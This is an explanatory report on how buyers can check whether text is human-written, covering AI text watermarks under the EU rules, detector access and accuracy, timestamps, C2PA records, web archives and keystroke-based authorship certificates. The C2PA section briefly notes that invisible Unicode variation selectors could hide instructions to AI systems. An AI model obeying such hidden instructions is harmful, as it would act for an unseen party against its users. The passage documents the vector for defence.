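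The instruction to use watermarks comes from a Code of Practice, not from the Act itself. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page explains that signing is voluntary and that the Code adds nothing to the legal duty. Signatories can show more simply that they comply, because regulators will mainly check whether they follow the Code. About 190 organisations have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

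The Code calls for at least two layers of marking on most content, such as signed metadata and a watermark. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), free-form text needs only one, because plain text cannot carry metadata. Providers must watermark such text if it is longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words). If someone edits the watermark out of a pasted essay, the essay has no second mark.

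The 200-token limit seems to have been based more on writing quality than on detection. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking harms the writing only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the limit with the major providers.

The Code also requires signatories to offer a way of detecting their marks, in principle for free. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee if detection is expensive. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups always get free access without volume limits. But the Portuguese law firm PLMJ notes that the Code restricts less reliable mechanisms to specialists, and gives watermark detection in free-form text as the example.

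By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that users needn't try each one in turn. They may offer a standard interface that routes a query to the right detector, put a publicly readable signpost in the content, run a shared detector with other signatories, or find a comparable solution. Nemecek and colleagues complain that no shared interface exists and that the Code doesn't specify one. Their criticism is a little harsh given the deadline and the listed options, but even with a common interface, each provider could still have to calibrate its own detector.

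The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt source code and short outputs such as captions and interface labels from the legal duty, as well as the translations and standard editing already mentioned, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's summary. Nemecek and colleagues treat code as subject to the same duty as prose, which conflicts with the Commission's reading.

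### The publisher's label

Article 50(4) creates a separate duty for deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems. They must visibly label deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as a chatbot's report on a local election in a newspaper. This label is for readers, whereas the mark that the provider puts in the wording is for software to detect.

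The publisher can leave off the label if someone has reviewed the text or it has gone through editorial control, provided a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the Code, the publisher must identify who holds that responsibility and document how review works, but doesn't have to record each review. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, adds that AI-written novels and marketing copy need no label.

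This exemption makes sense if the aim is to hold someone accountable for what a newspaper prints. It is no use to a buyer who wants human-written text, because an unlabelled article may be entirely machine-written even if its publisher followed every rule.

### Rules in China and California

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, apply to plain text. Providers must show a notice at the beginning, middle or end of generated text, or next to it in the interface, and must put a hidden label in the metadata of files. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them, so text copied without the notice is unlabelled. A provider may also omit the visible notice at a user's request if the user accepts the duty to label the text and the provider keeps a log for at least six months.

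California's AI Transparency Act, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, requires providers with more than a million monthly users to disclose AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool to detect them. It doesn't cover plain text. Of the three sets of rules, only Europe's has led providers to put a mark in the wording itself.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mark

The providers have made quite different choices about which text to mark, and none of them lets the general public run its text detector.

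| Provider | Text that carries a watermark | Who can run the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of 19 listed Claude models, worldwide | Eligible bodies such as regulators, media, researchers and schools; selected businesses checking their own Claude output |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex output for eligible users in the EU; API output anywhere, if the customer switches it on | Researchers and expert organisations, approved case by case |
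| Google | Most of its AI-generated text, including Gemini's | No public tool |

Anthropic marks text from supported models wherever people use them, including through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By early December, the supported models ranged from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2 and included many from before the law applied. The law does not require marking worldwide, but Anthropic says it has no durable way yet to limit the watermark to one region.

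OpenAI did limit its rollout. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, described a phased approach and called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would start marking text for eligible EU users over the following weeks. It also reports that companies using OpenAI's models through its API could turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but that it is off by default and available only for some models. If the broker's cousin in Ohio has ChatGPT write the beekeeping essay, the essay will have no watermark, whereas a current Claude model would mark it.

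OpenAI's method is called textGrain. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), an outside statistical analysis, describes it as a cross between the green and red lists and Aaronson's scheme. textGrain preserves the model's probabilities on average, and a fixed budget controls how much randomness in word choice the operator gives up for a stronger signal. This reduces repetitive output but, according to the same analysis, also makes the watermark harder to detect.

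OpenAI has published some detection rates, but Anthropic has published none for Claude. In OpenAI's tests on psychology content, with a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematical text. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%.

By these figures, a positive result on a 200-token passage is about 80 times as probable if the text carries OpenAI's mark as if it doesn't. A negative result is only about five times as probable for an unmarked passage as for a marked one, and the edits reduce that likelihood ratio to 1.2.

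OpenAI's public checking page accepts images, audio files and PDFs, and looks for C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks. The text watermark, textGrain, isn't among the signals it lists. A buyer who uploads the beekeeping essay as a PDF and gets a negative result therefore still doesn't know whether the essay carries textGrain.

Less information is available about Google. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reports that Google puts SynthID watermarks in most of its AI-generated text. Google has also released the SynthID-Text software, including a detector, but outsiders can't use the detector on Gemini's output because they don't have Google's keys.

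When the transition ended on 2 December, EU-wide technical standards for marking and the detailed rules for interoperable detection were still in preparation, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that day in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). Poland's enforcement office, which had been running since 28 October, can inspect companies, order them to stop using a system and impose fines. Whether OpenAI completed its European rollout by the deadline is unconfirmed.

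### What outsiders have been able to check

Nobody has published an independent audit of a text watermark in use. An auditor would need three things that only the provider can supply: matching outputs from the same model with and without the mark, a detector that returns a score as well as a verdict, and the settings that control the mark's strength. Google itself ran the comparison of 20 million Gemini responses, which covered user ratings.

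Nemecek and colleagues instead tested the public SynthID-Text software on two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 questions, they generated an answer with the watermark, an answer without it, and a second unwatermarked answer from a different random starting point to show how much answers vary anyway. On prose, the watermark had no more effect than a new starting point. A language model comparing unlabeled answers preferred the watermarked one 50.1% of the time for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama, counting ties as half.

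The watermark made no measurable difference to Gemma's results on programming problems, but the share of Llama's programs that passed their tests fell from 63.8% to 60.7%. The watermark was nearly undetectable in code. Between a quarter and a third of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without it.

Detection in prose was weak too. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test caught 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. Those rates are well below OpenAI's figures for textGrain, but the models, subjects and detectors all differed, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple average of the scores, and Google also distributes a trained detector that may do better. Still, the Code's duty begins at 200 tokens, and at that length a provider can watermark every text and have a detector that misses many of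 them.

Some assurances are beyond any outside experiment. Anthropic states that the watermark can't be traced to a person, an organisation or a chat. The published method does carry no such information. But a provider could give every customer a separate key and identify the customer by finding which key fits, and the text would look the same to an outsider. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this. An auditor would have to inspect how it manages its keys, and no body has accreditation for such work. (Users could check for themselves whether Claude's text contains hidden characters, and on that point Anthropic's account held up.)

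### What a mark or its absence is worth

A positive result means that a participating model probably processed the text, though a person may have composed the original. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark, not the user or the prompt. A buyer who wants human wording has good reason to reject a marked essay, but the watermark alone does not prove that the seller lied.

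A watermark can also expose a false date. Anthropic began watermarking in August 2026, so if the essay supposedly written in 2015 carries one of its marks, this version is at most a few months old. The teacher might have asked Claude to reword an essay that really was from 2015, but she would then need to produce the original.

The absence of a mark is far less informative than its presence. Text that Claude wrote in 2024 has no watermark, even though Anthropic has since added marking to some older models. ChatGPT's output outside the EU is normally unmarked. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can delete the watermarking step, and a provider that ignores the law may never have included one. Short length, paraphrase and translation can also make a mark undetectable.

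Suppose half the AI-written essays on offer come from a marked model whose detector catches 80% of them, and the other half come from models with no mark. With a 1% false positive rate, 99% of human essays pass the test, and so do about 60% of the AI essays. A human essay is then about 1.7 times as likely to pass as an AI essay. Even a detector that never missed a mark would raise this ratio only to about 2, because unmarked essays would still pass as often as human ones. A dishonest seller would choose an unmarked model for every essay, which brings the ratio down to 1.

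### Arguments for and against the rules

The best argument for the rules is that voluntary marking had mostly failed. OpenAI developed a text watermark years ago and withheld it, and only Google put one into a large consumer product. Within about two months of the law taking effect, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to marking text. As a result, more of the chatbot answers that people paste unchanged are detectable. Each provider can also run its own detector over the text it collects for training, though that detector won't catch a rival's output.

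There is little evidence for the loudest complaint about watermarks, that they make the writing worse. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and a removal tool collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had shown that it worked. The tests on open models found no loss of quality in prose and at most a small loss in code, but they don't settle the matter for Claude. Nemecek and colleagues blame the panic on users having no way to check.

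Stan objects that the marks don't match the law, since Claude can mark a proofread email that the Act exempts, while a signed-off AI article needs no label. Her email example is weaker than it sounds, because the mark may not be detectable after only a grammar check. Heavier polishing is a problem, though. OpenAI worried in 2024 that detection would harm non-native speakers most, because they rely more on AI to improve their English. A second-language writer who uses Claude openly may be flagged, while a content farm using an open-weight model is not. People can currently dispute a result only through the company that produced it.

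Deciding who should have access to the detectors is harder. A company that buys human text may be unable to run the tests, because it isn't clear that Anthropic or OpenAI would give it access. Opening the detectors to everyone would help that company, but it would also let the broker edit each machine-written essay until the mark was no longer detected and then deliver it. OpenAI gives a different reason for keeping its detector off the public web, which is the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. The February 2027 deadline will make the detectors easier to query together, but it doesn't require providers to give the buyer access.

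## Signed provenance records, trusted timestamps and web archives

A missing watermark or a passing result from an AI detector is weak evidence that a person wrote a text. A buyer of human writing can get better evidence from records separate from the text, preferably made long before the sale. Archival custody provides such records for papers an institution acquired early. Ordinary digital files need another kind of record, such as a timestamp, a signed provenance record or a web archive's capture of the page.

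### Linking documents so that nobody can backdate one

A laboratory notebook has numbered, sewn-in pages, so a scientist can't easily insert an entry later. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a way to give digital files the same protection. They first considered a digital safe-deposit box, in which a timestamping service keeps a copy of each document it receives and records the date. But the service could read the document, lose it, or agree to record a false date.

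If she sends only the essay's hash, the service can't read the essay. If the service adds the date, signs the result and returns it to her, it doesn't have to store anything. It could still sign a false date, though, so Haber and Stornetta linked the certificates together. Certificate number n is

C_n = (n, t_n, id_n, y_n; L_n)

where t is the time, id the client's number and y the hash of her document. The last part, L_n, holds the time, client number and document hash from the previous certificate, plus a hash of that certificate's own linking information.

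If the teacher's certificate is number 5,001, number 5,002 contains her essay's hash, and number 5,003 contains a value that depends on that hash. To replace her essay with the cousin's later, the service would have to change certificates that other clients already hold. It can't postdate an essay either, because it would need details of requests that nobody has made yet. The service could cheat only by preparing a whole false chain, long enough that anyone checking it would give up.

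Haber and Stornetta also described a scheme with no central service. The document's hash selects a set of other users, effectively at random, and each of them dates and signs the hash. If one user in ten is willing to lie and a stamp needs 20 signatures, a forger would have to try about 10²⁰ hashes to find one that selects only liars.

*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) introduced the idea of publishing a hash in a newspaper. Libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm, so nobody could alter all the copies. The company Surety has used these methods since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with a New York Times in which Surety's latest hash at the time is circled.

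### One published hash for a million documents

A newspaper advertisement doesn't have room for a million hashes, so Bayer and colleagues used a tree to combine many hashes into one. For four essays with hashes a, b, c and d, the service hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd. It then hashes ab and cd together and publishes only the result, called the root.

The owner of the third essay keeps the essay and the values d and ab. To check her claim, a buyer hashes the essay to get c, combines it with d to get cd, and combines that with ab. If the result matches the root in the newspaper, the essay existed before the newspaper came out. The owner also has to note whether each value goes on the left or the right, because the order changes the hash.

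Each level of the tree halves the number of values, so a tree over 2²⁰ (1,048,576) documents has 20 levels, and the proof for any one document needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take 640 bytes, and three more bytes can record whether each goes on the left or right. Doubling the number of documents adds one hash to each proof, whereas following a simple chain of certificates could take as many steps as there are documents. A company that buys a million essays could stamp them all at once and later prove the date of one without showing anyone the others.

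### Timestamp authorities

The internet standard for timestamps uses a simpler design. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually known as RFC 3161, defines a timestamp authority that receives a hash, adds the time from a reliable clock, and signs both. The authority never sees the document. The signed token must not identify the requester, so it isn't evidence of who wrote the text. The standard doesn't require authorities to link their tokens, and a buyer has to trust that the authority didn't sign a false date.

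Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, courts presume that the time on a "qualified" timestamp is accurate and that the data has not changed since. Only providers approved by a national supervisor can issue one. Che and colleagues note that the stamp must be bound to the data in a way that reasonably rules out undetectable changes. Courts can also admit ordinary timestamps, but without that presumption.

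### Anchoring in Bitcoin

OpenTimestamps replaces the authority with Bitcoin's public ledger. Todd, a Bitcoin software developer, announced it in 2016. The ledger consists of blocks of transactions, and computers around the world add a new block about every ten minutes. Each block begins with an 80-byte header that contains an approximate time and the root of a hash tree over the block's transactions.

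The OpenTimestamps servers collect hashes from many users, combine them in a tree, and put its root into one Bitcoin transaction. A proof lists the steps that lead from a file's hash to a block header, and anyone with a copy of the ledger can repeat them. One of Peter Todd's sample files for OpenTimestamps contains only the words "Hello World!". A transaction contains the file's hash, and eleven further steps connect that transaction to a block from 28 May 2015. If someone had stamped an essay that day, a reader could still check the timestamp now.

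Todd considers a block's time very likely to be accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certain to be accurate to within a day. That may be too imprecise for a dispute over a filing deadline, but it is enough to tell 2015 from 2024. Users pay nothing because one transaction can cover an unlimited number of files.

The software returns a stamp in about a second, before Bitcoin has confirmed anything, and the stamp depends on a server to supply the rest of the proof later. After a few hours, the user can download the complete proof and no longer needs the server. If she never downloads it and the servers disappear, she can't prove the date.

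*Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026) proposes using OpenTimestamps for services that keep public logs of signed statements, but it is one person's draft, not an adopted standard.

### What a timestamp proves

A valid timestamp proves that the exact file existed by the stated time. It doesn't show who wrote the text, whether the writer was human, or how much earlier it was written. If an essay from 1987 and one that a chatbot produced a minute ago are both stamped today, they receive equally valid stamps with the same date. Haber and Stornetta warned that a stamp is generally evidence only against backdating, because any amount of time may pass between writing and stamping. For the same reason, Che and colleagues object to stamping saved chatbot answers to establish when a model generated them.

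A writer can also set an earliest possible date for a file by including something nobody could have predicted. If the teacher puts the hash of this morning's latest Bitcoin block at the top of her file and timestamps the file tonight, she must have made the file today. But the prose could be older, since she could have pasted in an old essay below the hash.

A timestamp also doesn't show that a text was the only version. Todd gives the example of a colleague who denies having said something in an online chat a year ago. A stamped log wouldn't settle the dispute, because anyone who expected it could have stamped two conflicting logs and later produced the more useful one.

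For human origin, only a stamp older than fluent machine writing is enough by itself.

### Ageing algorithms and stolen keys

Timestamps are unusually sensitive to advances in code-breaking. Haber and Stornetta point out that breaking the hash function behind a timestamp casts doubt on all the old stamps, whereas breaking the one behind a payment system leaves past payments valid.

The harm from a broken hash function depends on the kind of break. Todd's *SHA1 Is Broken, But It's Still Good Enough for OpenTimestamps* demonstrates the milder kind with a single proof from May 2017 that fits two different files, because both have the same hash under SHA-1, an old hash function. An attacker can produce such a pair only by making both files together, so both must have existed by the date of the stamp. The proof of date is still valid, but nobody can tell from the hash which of the two files its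 owner originally showed to others.

The dangerous kind of break is a preimage attack, in which someone creates a new file to match an existing hash. A forger could use one to attach a 2015 timestamp to an essay written this morning. According to Todd, researchers had managed a preimage attack on only one well-known hash function, Snefru-2 from 1990.

To keep a timestamp reliable, the owner has to renew it before its hash function is broken. Bayer and colleagues explain that the owner must stamp the document and its old certificate together, using a newer method. Haber and Stornetta had suggested renewing only the certificate, which was a mistake because the certificate contains only the old hash, and a forger who had broken the old function could find a different document that matched it.

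A timestamp authority's private key can also be stolen. The thief can then sign tokens with any past date, and genuine tokens signed with the same key can no longer be trusted either. Adams and colleagues suggest keeping a log of every token the authority has issued, or getting a second token from another authority. If an authority retires its key without a theft, the old tokens remain valid as long as the public revocation record gives the reason.

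A timestamp can also keep an ordinary signature credible after the signing key is stolen. Suppose the teacher signs her essay in 2026 and has the signature timestamped then, and in 2028 someone steals her laptop with the private key on it. The thief can now sign anything in her name, but a buyer can still accept the 2026 signature because only she had the key when it was timestamped. Losing the key is less harmful than having it stolen, since she can't sign anything new with it but her old signatures still pass the check.

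### What a C2PA record contains

Unlike a timestamp, a signed provenance record can contain information about how a text came about. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the standard behind Content Credentials, which is also called C2PA. The technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the record a manifest.

Suppose the teacher exports her essay as a PDF from a word processor that supports the standard. The software first writes assertions, which are separate statements about the file, such as which program created it or whether a model generated the content. It also computes a hash of the content, so that nobody can move the record to another essay. It then gathers the hashes of all these parts into a claim and signs it with a private key. A certificate connects the key to a named signer.

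To verify a signed provenance record, software recomputes the hashes, checks the signature, and confirms that the certificate comes from an issuer on a trust list. C2PA (2025) describes separate trust lists for signers and timestamp authorities, both part of a programme that checks products against the specification. If the signing program was offline, another program can add a timestamp later, but this proves only that the file existed by that later date.

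A signature proves who made a claim, but not that the claim is true. The signer is often the company that makes the software, which usually doesn't know where the words came from. If a teacher pastes a chatbot's essay into her word processor, the software can sign an accurate record that she created the document there. A trust list doesn't solve this, because it only covers who may sign.

A record that AI was used deserves more trust than a record that it was not. An AI company knows which text its model produced and has little to gain by falsely labelling human work as the model's output, while a seller of human text has an obvious reason to claim that no model was involved. Anyone can delete a record of AI use, so the absence of one is almost no evidence that a human wrote the text.

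### Hidden characters in plain text

If someone copies an essay from a PDF and pastes it into an email, the signed provenance record is not copied with it. C2PA's implementation guidance suggests keeping the record in a repository outside the file for formats that can't hold one. But the repository still has to match the pasted text to the right record, and an exact hash won't match if the email program changes a single space or quotation mark.

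Plain text has no place for metadata, but C2PA has tried to embed some in it. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, explain the scheme in version 2.3 of the specification. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 variation selectors, which are invisible characters used to select a different form of the character before them, such as a colour emoji instead of a black-and-white one. A byte also has 256 possible values, so a program can write a signed record as a string of invisible characters, one for each byte.

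The record can then stay with the text when someone copies it, but it takes up a lot of space. A 5,000-byte record adds 5,000 invisible characters, about as many as the visible ones in a 900-word essay. Most variation selectors take four bytes each in UTF-8, so the invisible characters would occupy nearly 20,000 bytes, roughly four times as much as the essay.

Constable and Hadley accept that C2PA placed the characters where they are unlikely to disturb searching or display. But they object that the scheme breaks Unicode's rules, under which a variation selector must follow a character whose appearance it can change. In January 2026 the Unicode Consortium's technical committee discussed the scheme's fragility and security and recommended a formal liaison with C2PA.

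A proposal from March would create another problem for C2PA. In *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) propose that software display misplaced selectors as the missing-character symbol, a small box, because attackers could use them to hide information from readers, including instructions to AI systems. Software that followed this rule would show thousands of these boxes in a text with an embedded C2PA record.

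C2PA has nevertheless kept the method. According to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 has separate methods for three kinds of text:

- web pages carry the record in a script or link element;
- structured files, such as program code, carry it in a visible comment or header block;
- unstructured text carries it in invisible characters.

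The PyPI project's developers claim that its invisible characters persist through copying and pasting. That is plausible for a simple paste between two programs, but any website that strips invisible characters for security would delete the record. A company that cleans text before training a model on it may also delete it.

In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. The test didn't cover text, but text may fare worse, because video files have a dedicated place for the metadata and plain text doesn't.

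When a text has lost its provenance record, a search for its exact words may still turn up an earlier copy. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* recommends that platforms offer such a search within one click. It also suggests that AI companies could let search engines index the output of their free models, which would raise privacy problems. Finding no match shows little, since the text may be new writing by a human or a machine. A match on an old web page is much more useful if someone can prove the page's age.

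### Web archives as witnesses to a date

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine includes the time of each capture in the address of the archived page. An address containing 20150614093000 refers to a capture at 9:30 UTC on 14 June 2015. The archive's own systems set this time, so it does not depend on any date printed on the page, which the site's owner can change. If a blog post dated 2012 first appears in a capture from 2015, the capture shows only that the post existed by 2015.

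Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose collections supply much of the text used to train language models, records a capture time and a hash for each page. It publishes its crawls in dated batches, and many laboratories and universities have downloaded them. To falsify a capture from a 2015 batch convincingly, a forger would have to change those copies too. Common Crawl collects only a sample of the web, so a page's absence from a batch is no evidence that it did not exist.

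American courts generally accept Wayback captures if someone explains where they came from. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a federal appeals court approved their use after an Internet Archive employee described how the archive works and compared the screenshots with its stored copies. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), another appeals court ruled that a judge could not simply assume an archived page was accurate. The Internet Archive provides a standard affidavit for such cases, in which it warns that a capture's date applies to the page's main file and that the images may have been captured on other days.

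A web archive stores a page's text, images and scripts as separate files, often captured at different times, and a browser reassembles them when someone opens the page. In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington showed that outsiders could exploit this without breaking into the archive. If an old page loads a script that the archive never saved, whoever controls the script's address today can have a new script archived there. The new script may then run inside the old page and change what a reader sees.

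An archive's operator could also alter its captures. To demonstrate this, researchers set up a private archive called "Michael's Evil Wayback" and captured a NASA climate page in July 2017. The capture showed a carbon dioxide level of 406.31 parts per million when they opened it in August, but 270.31 in October.

Storing a hash of a displayed archived page on a blockchain wouldn't make the page verifiable, as Nelson (2018) argues in *Blockchain Can Not Be Used To Verify Replayed Archived Web Pages*. Even an honest archive may assemble a page slightly differently each time, which changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. A buyer should ask for the stored file instead of a screenshot and look for the essay there. An essay is easier to verify than a whole page because its words are usually all in the main file. If two independent archives captured the same words, a forger would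 have had to deceive both.

Archives can only provide evidence about pages that they were able to collect and still hold. Reddit began blocking the Wayback Machine from most of its pages in August 2025 because AI companies had taken Reddit posts from the archive. The New York Times has also blocked the Internet Archive's crawlers, and many publishers block Common Crawl's. These blocks reduce the independent evidence available for new writing but don't affect existing captures. However, a site's owner can ask the Internet Archive to withdraw old captures from public view, and a buyer could then lose the only public evidence of an essay's date.

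### Which methods work for old text

The methods differ most in whether anyone can still use them for a text that already exists.

| Method | Whom or what the buyer must trust | Cost | Use for an essay from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The authority, or the Bitcoin ledger; in both cases the hash function | Nothing or a small fee | Proves the date only if someone stamped the essay then |
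| C2PA record | The signer, and whoever issued the certificate | Compatible software and a certificate | Shows only what a signer claims now, as the standard dates from 2022 |
| Web archive | The archive's clock, storage and staff | Nothing for most users | Good evidence of the date if the archive captured the essay then |

The teacher can't prove that her beekeeping essay existed in 2015 by timestamping it today, but a hash of the essay that an archive recorded in 2015 would prove it, provided the buyer has reason to trust the date of that record.

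A timestamp on the archive's own holdings can supply that reason. In 2017 Todd timestamped about 750 million files in the Internet Archive. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* explains that any later change to those files can be detected, even if the archive makes it. If the teacher had uploaded her essay as a document in 2015 and Todd had timestamped it, she could prove that it existed by 2017, two years later than she claims but well before ChatGPT.

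Digital Journal's *Internet Archive ‘carbon dated’ using Bitcoin technology* reports that this work covered books, films, documents and software but not yet the Wayback Machine's captures of web pages. The public page that offered the proofs went offline and was still down more than five years later. Bitcoin's ledger still contains the final hashes, but a file's owner can't use them to prove its date without the steps that connect the file to the ledger.

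Archives could still timestamp their old holdings. *Time-stamping an urgent neglected AI safety measure*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an archive first sign a statement about a text and then have the signature timestamped. If the Internet Archive had done this in 2023 for a text it dated to 1987, the timestamp would prove that the archive had made that claim by 2023, though readers would still have to trust the archive about the 1987 date. But someone who stole the archive's key in 2030 couldn't produce a statement with a 2023 timestamp for an essay that a chatbot had just written.

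## Records of the writing process and certificates of human authorship

A timestamp on a new essay can't show who composed it, and detectors and watermark tests examine only the finished wording. A writer today can keep better evidence, called a process record, while she works.

The simplest process record is a folder of dated drafts. Online editors often keep a more detailed history automatically. The High Court used such a history to see that Craig Wright had adjusted the spacing in LaTeX files he claimed were old. A keystroke logger records the time of every key press, so a reader can see where the writer paused, what she deleted and which passages she pasted in. A signature and a timestamp can make later changes to the log detectable. A supervisor can also watch the writer at work and take notes, which requires no software.

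People usually revise and switch between tasks as they compose a text. In *ScholaWrite*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to record about 61,500 edits by ten computer science students writing research papers over four months. New text accounted for 57% of the edits and revision for about 25%, and students switched between three or more kinds of task in more than half of the working sessions. Someone who copies out a finished text has no reason to work like this, so a process record may reveal copying.

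### Humanly's inspectable certificates

*HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform, Humanly, that records a writing session and issues a certificate for it. Suppose the buyer commissions a new essay from the schoolteacher. The buyer sets the rules, which can include a time limit, a ban on pasting, and one of four levels of AI help, from none to a full assistant. The teacher sees the rules and writes in Humanly's editor. The platform logs her typing, deletions, pastes and use of the built-in assistant, as well as when she leaves the window and returns.

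The certificate gives the proportions of the final text that the writer typed, pasted or took from the assistant. It also includes the rules, the log and a replay of the essay being written. Humanly signs selected parts of the certificate.

Zhu and colleagues surveyed three groups of paid online participants, with 30 usable responses from each. One group set writing tasks, one wrote, and one read certificates. On a five-point scale, the readers gave the certificates an average of 4.36 for fairness and trustworthiness. The writers averaged 3.73 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety, and some were uneasy about the recording. The survey collected opinions about the system and didn't test whether readers could recognise a misleading certificate.

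A separate experiment tested Humanly's typing detector, which estimates whether a person or a program operated the keyboard. It used 17 sessions by people and 20 in which an AI agent running GPT-5.5 controlled the browser. The detector caught 17 of the 20 agent sessions and wrongly flagged none of the human ones. With only 17 human sessions, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 16%. Every session allowed pasting and AI help, so identifying who operated the editor did not establish who composed the text.

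### Proving a log without revealing it

A full keystroke log contains every abandoned sentence, and many writers would not want a buyer to see it. With a zero-knowledge proof, a writer can convince a buyer that a statement about the log is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend says they differ. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. If she couldn't see a difference, she would guess correctly half the time, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

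Condrey (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, applies the idea to writing, using equations instead of repeated questions. Condrey works for Writerslogic, a company that develops process evidence. A program on the writer's computer records her typing and produces a 256-byte proof every 30 seconds. Each proof is meant to establish four things:

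- each of 12 measures of her typing is within three standard deviations of the population average;
- sampled links in a slow chain of hashes are correct;
- the checkpoints are in order and at least a minimum time apart;
- the changes to the text belong to that checkpoint.

The verifier learns only whether each checkpoint passes. Each link in the hash chain is computed from the previous one, so a forger can't finish an hour's work sooner by dividing it among many computers. A dishonest broker could still run a thousand false sessions at the same time.

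The main weakness is that the writer controls the computer. The proof shows that values satisfying the rules exist, but a program could have generated them without anyone typing.

Condrey's working prototype took 23.4 seconds on an Apple laptop to produce the proofs for a one-hour session. The security tests used existing typing data and simulated forgeries, with no live writers. The system was 94.2% accurate at one privacy setting against a crude forger who picked random values within the permitted ranges. Simulated forgers who knew or could learn the rules got past the system as built nearly every time.

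Condrey proposes extra checks on how the 12 measures vary together and over time. With these checks, the three strongest forgers would still pass about 70% of individual checkpoints, but their chance of passing a whole hour would be less than one in a trillion. This last figure is only Condrey's calculation, which treats most checkpoints as independent.

The same multiplication implies that the system would also reject honest writers. If an honest writer's measures varied from checkpoint to checkpoint as much as they do across the population, she would pass one checkpoint 96.8% of the time (0.9973¹²), but all 120 in an hour only about 2% of the time. A real person's checkpoints resemble one another, so most people would do much better, though unusual typists might fail repeatedly. But if checkpoints are that similar, a forger who passes one is also more likely to pass the next. Condrey acknowledges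 that the system needs a trial with at least 200 live writers, followed by attacks from an independent team.

### Can a log distinguish composing from copying?

The teacher could have a chatbot on her phone write an essay, then type it into her laptop. The log would accurately record a person typing, although a model had composed the text. Zhu and colleagues concede that a writer can defeat their certificate this way or by dictating the text. Humanly records when she switches away from the writing window, but not when she looks at her phone.

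People type differently when copying text than when composing it. In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (2024), Crossley, Holmes and colleagues distinguished copied essays from original ones with 99% accuracy. Participants who copied an essay typed in long, steady bursts, with short pauses and few revisions. The review *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) cites another controlled experiment that was over 95% accurate. Accuracy was lower, between about 75% and 86%, in *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024), which compared unassisted writing with AI-assisted writing.

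Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, offers an explanation. A person who is composing has to work out difficult passages as she types, so she pauses before them. A person who is copying only has to read them. The proposed measure is a rank correlation,

CLC = ρ(c, τ)

where c is the complexity of each word, for example how unexpected it is after the words before it, and τ is the pause before it. The measure would be 1 if longer pauses always came before more complex words, and 0 if there were no relation. Condrey reports values of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. However, the two ranges come largely from different datasets, so differences between the people and the tasks may explain part of the gap.

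A classifier that used a stand-in for this correlation and six other features reached an AUROC of 0.83 on data from 4,971 writers, across four kinds of attack. It would therefore rank a genuine session above a forged one about 83% of the time, which is too weak to certify an individual essay.

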